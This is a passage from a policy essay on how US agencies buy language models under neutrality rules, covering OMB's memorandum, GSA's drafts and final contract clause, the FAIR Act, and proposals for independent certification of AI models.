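The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, had 120 days to explain how to apply the order. It took 141 days, issuing the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) on 11 December. The memorandum requires agencies to include the principles in every new contract for a language model. Where practicable, agencies should also add them to existing contracts, at the latest before extending those contracts. By 11 March 2026, agencies had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles.

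Every vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a model or system card (a developer's report on a model's training, risks and test scores), guidance for users, and a way for users to send feedback. Most large developers already publish these, so this minimum requirement adds little to what a careful buyer could find out without it.

An agency may ask for more if it thinks the intended use calls for it. It can ask for the system prompt, what kinds of output the vendor's filters block, any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. OMB gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test. If a reseller has added its own instructions or filters, the agency can ask about those too. This longer list would also help a research service.

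Hickok (2026) criticized the memorandum in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because the vendor chooses the prompts and grader, and an agency that receives a score of 95% may have no way to tell whether the test covered work like its own.

### The contract clause in three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies use, so its standard wording reaches a large part of the federal market. It published the first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026 and a second draft in June. The final clause took effect on 19 October. The table shows how the parts on neutrality changed.

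| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Ensure that the model follows them | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| DEI named as a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on building in partisan judgements | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government may suspend use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
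| Vendor's share of shutdown costs | All reasonable costs | Capped, and only after written notice | At most 25% of the affected order |

The March draft banned partisan judgements without the executive order's exception for those a user requests, so a vendor that read it literally could have blocked the press officer's speech. The draft also barred models from refusing government work on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies.

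The June draft dropped the reference to DEI and gave vendors more protection, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The government would have to explain why it thought a model broke the principles and give the vendor time to fix the problem. Vendors still objected. A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, told GSA that companies which only operate or resell someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which offers other developers' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

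GSA dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles" from the final clause, leaving vendors with a duty close to truth-seeking alone. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may still run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choice. The vendor must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. An agency that dislikes the test results can stop using the model without waiting for the vendor to fix it. Vendors therefore promise less about neutrality than in the June draft, while the government has more freedom to act on its own judgment of whether a model is neutral.

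The GSA's final AI contract clause covers chatbots and document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The June draft exempted models inside common products such as word processors, where much routine summarizing happens.

### How matters stand in late 2026

The executive order and OMB's memorandum remain in force, and agencies are still working out how to apply them. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on both principles in October. OMB exempts national security systems from the memorandum but encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

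GSA issued its clause as a "class deviation", which lets it use new contract terms before formal rulemaking. It still has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, so the wording could change again. OMB's memorandum will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The next presidential term begins in January 2029, so the detailed federal standard could lapse before any new administration applies it.

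### Why these rules do not bind Congress

The executive order applies to executive departments, military departments, government corporations and "independent establishments". The last term excludes the Government Accountability Office here, because the order cites only the paragraph of federal law on establishments in the executive branch, and the GAO is in the next paragraph. The order also doesn't cover the House, the Senate, the Congressional Budget Office or the Library of Congress, which includes the CRS, because they belong to the legislative branch.

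GSA's clause could still appear in a legislative body's contract. The March draft defined "Government" as any entity entitled to buy through GSA, and federal property law gives that right to some legislative bodies, including the Library of Congress. If the Library bought a chatbot through GSA, the contract might include the clause. The clause would then govern what the supplier owes the Library, but analysts at the Library's Congressional Research Service (CRS) would still follow CRS's own rules on what a fair summary contains.

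A bill in Congress would write similar requirements into law. Representative Harriet Hageman, a Republican, introduced the FAIR Act (H.R. 5315) on 11 September 2025. According to congress.wiki (2025), the bill would allow agencies to buy and use only language models that are truthful, neutral and nonpartisan, and it names DEI as its example of an ideology. The House sent it to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform the same day, and by the end of 2025 it had gone no further. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

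The FAIR Act would make the standard more stable, because a president can revoke an executive order in a day, while repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. It would also make the standard's choice of example harder to remove. The act covers federal agencies, so, like the order, it would probably not apply to the Congressional Research Service (CRS).

### Rules for the people who use the tools

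British guidance mostly regulates officials rather than products. The UK government's AI Playbook of February 2025 sets out ten principles for public bodies. Under these principles, officials should know a tool's limitations, use it lawfully and ethically, and keep meaningful human control at the right stages. None requires a politically neutral model. Earlier guidance for civil servants warned that generative AI outputs are prone to bias and misinformation, and told staff to check them and cite them appropriately. It also told staff not to enter sensitive information, or anything that revealed the government's intentions, into public chatbots.

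Under the Civil Service Code, an official who sends a minister a slanted AI draft is answerable for it, whatever the supplier promised. This standard has lasted through several changes of government, but it relies on officials to catch faults they may be unable to see. A civil servant can check a summary against the bill, but she cannot tell from the draft whether the same tool describes the other party's bills more favourably. To find that out, she needs the kind of test results that the US Office of Management and Budget lets federal agencies demand.

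The US House of Representatives also focuses its rules on users. Its limits on staff use of chatbots protect confidentiality and keep a person responsible for the text. They would not prevent an accurate but one-sided summary.

A proposal in California in late 2026 would go much further and ban the use of AI to write state laws. Legislatures could enforce a ban without defining neutrality, but they would need to know who used a chatbot, and they are bad at finding that out. If the ban covered only the text of laws, staff could still use AI for the summaries that members read before they vote.

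### The federal definitions beside the professional codes

Truth-seeking is close to what the British code calls objectivity. Ideological neutrality is harder to match. Civil servants owe equal service to successive governments, and research services owe it to all current members, but the executive order has no clear equivalent of this duty. The table applies each standard to four things an assistant might do with the voter identification bill, assuming that staff then use the assistant's text.

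| The assistant's output | Executive order | British Civil Service Code | Research service rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| States without evidence that voter impersonation is common | Breaks truth-seeking | Breaks objectivity | Breaks the rules on evidence |
| Omits the free identity card by accident | Unclear, because the developer's duty covers intentional judgements | Breaks objectivity if the minister needs the fact | Fails the members who rely on the provision |
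| Writes better speeches for one party than for the other | Unclear, because each user asked for a one-sided text | Breaks impartiality if the quality changes with the government | Breaks even-handedness |
| Recommends the bill when a user asks for advice | Allowed | Allowed in private advice to ministers | Not allowed at the CRS |

The order's ban on "intentionally" encoding judgements does not cover unintended political leans, though its general demand for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" may. The Claude models that gave left-of-centre groups in the European Parliament fuller coverage probably did so without anyone at Anthropic intending it. A research service would have to correct such a lean whatever its cause.

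Professional codes also rely on institutions to interpret them. A CRS analyst who is unsure whether a paragraph goes too far can ask a manager who has read hundreds of similar ones. For vendors trying to determine what counts as an ideological dogma, the order gives one example and the final clause gives none.

### The case for letting the buyer insist

Governments already require nonpartisan work from their employees, and it seems reasonable to require the same of a tool that does part of that work. The executive order does not regulate the private market, so companies may still sell socialist or conservative chatbots to the public. But an agency that needs a fair summary of 10,000 consultation responses has good reason to buy a different product.

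Without such rules, the vendor decides what counts as fair, and voters cannot remove a vendor. A contract at least gives a public body the right to see the system prompt and test results, and to cancel if the answers are bad. The seven-day notice is especially useful because the buyer then knows when to test again.

The revisions to the clause also count in favour of the process. GSA published two drafts, received more than 75 comments on the second, and removed the terms that vendors found hardest to apply. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal and that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

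### The case against letting the party in power define bias

Politicians who buy AI for the government have an interest in what counts as neutral. On the day he signed the order, Trump said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A future Democratic president could use the same powers against models that he or she thought played down racism or climate change, and both presidents would describe the result as neutral.

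The result of a neutrality test depends heavily on which questions the government asks. Suppose a model makes a left-leaning slip in 10% of its answers on one set of topics and a right-leaning slip in 10% on another. An agency that tests it with 90 questions from the first set and 10 from the second should expect nine left-leaning slips and one right-leaning slip. The next administration could reverse the proportions and get the opposite result from the same model, even if both tests judged every answer correctly.

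In its March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its test questions and methods secret. Keeping the questions secret stops vendors from training on them, but if the methods were secret too, the opposition could not check whether the test was fair.

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she wants the government to test models for bias. She worries that officials could use "unsolicited ideological content" to mean whatever they decide to call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the final clause leaves less room for such misuse than the drafts did, but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

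The problem is worse because government and opposition use the same products. Federal agencies buy from the companies whose chatbots the House has approved. If a vendor retrained its main model to satisfy an agency, the change would also reach opposition members' offices, and perhaps legislatures abroad. The vendor could instead put the agency's wishes in a system prompt or sell agencies a separate version, but it would have to build and test that version.

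Vendors also have reason to avoid displeasing the administration. In November 2026, Trump issued an order on contractors' dealings with Congress, shortly before the Democrats take control there. The order lets agencies suspend or bar companies that fail to comply, according to *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026). A vendor that sells to both branches might now hesitate to tell a congressional committee that an agency had pressed it to change a model's answers.

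These objections do not rule out all purchasing conditions. They are strongest against vague terms that officials enforce at their own discretion, and much weaker against disclosure requirements, which give both political parties the same information if the agency publishes what it receives.

### Who could certify an assistant

A standard meant to outlast a government should read the same if the parties swapped places. "Do not favour dogmas such as DEI" fails this test, because a Democratic administration would choose a different example. "Require the same strength of evidence for a claim whichever party makes it" and "include the main objection to a bill equally often whoever sponsors it" both pass. A certifier should use rules like these two, which leave officials less to interpret.

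The obvious candidates for testing whether AI models are neutral all have drawbacks. Vendors know their models best but have a financial interest in the results. The General Services Administration (GSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have the staff to run tests, but both answer to the president. A university or private laboratory is further from politics but may depend on vendors or the government for money. A legislature's own administration usually answers to the majority party, and the majority in Congress is about to change.

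An audit office is better protected from political pressure. The head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term, and in the UK a committee chair from the opposition must agree to the candidate for the equivalent post. But approving each chatbot before purchase would be a management decision, which auditors are supposed to leave to the bodies they audit. An auditor who had certified a ministry's assistant would also find it hard to review the ministry's use of it impartially later.

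Dividing the work would be safer. A committee with equal numbers of government and opposition members could write the standard and change it only with a majority on each side, so the old text would stay in force when they disagreed. After nominees from both sides had checked the mix of topics, an outside laboratory could run the tests with unpublished questions. The audit office would then examine whether the laboratory had followed the published method. Either side could block an improvement, and a small third party would have no say unless the committee made room for it.

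The certificate should be narrow, because no laboratory can settle whether a model is neutral. It should name the model version, the system prompt and the type of institution, and report a result such as "mentioned the main objection in 91% of summaries with a Democratic sponsor and 90% with a Republican one". It would no longer apply once the supplier changed the model, so a term in GSA's March draft is worth copying. That term required the vendor, where reasonably possible, to give the government 30 days to evaluate a major new version before withdrawing the old one.
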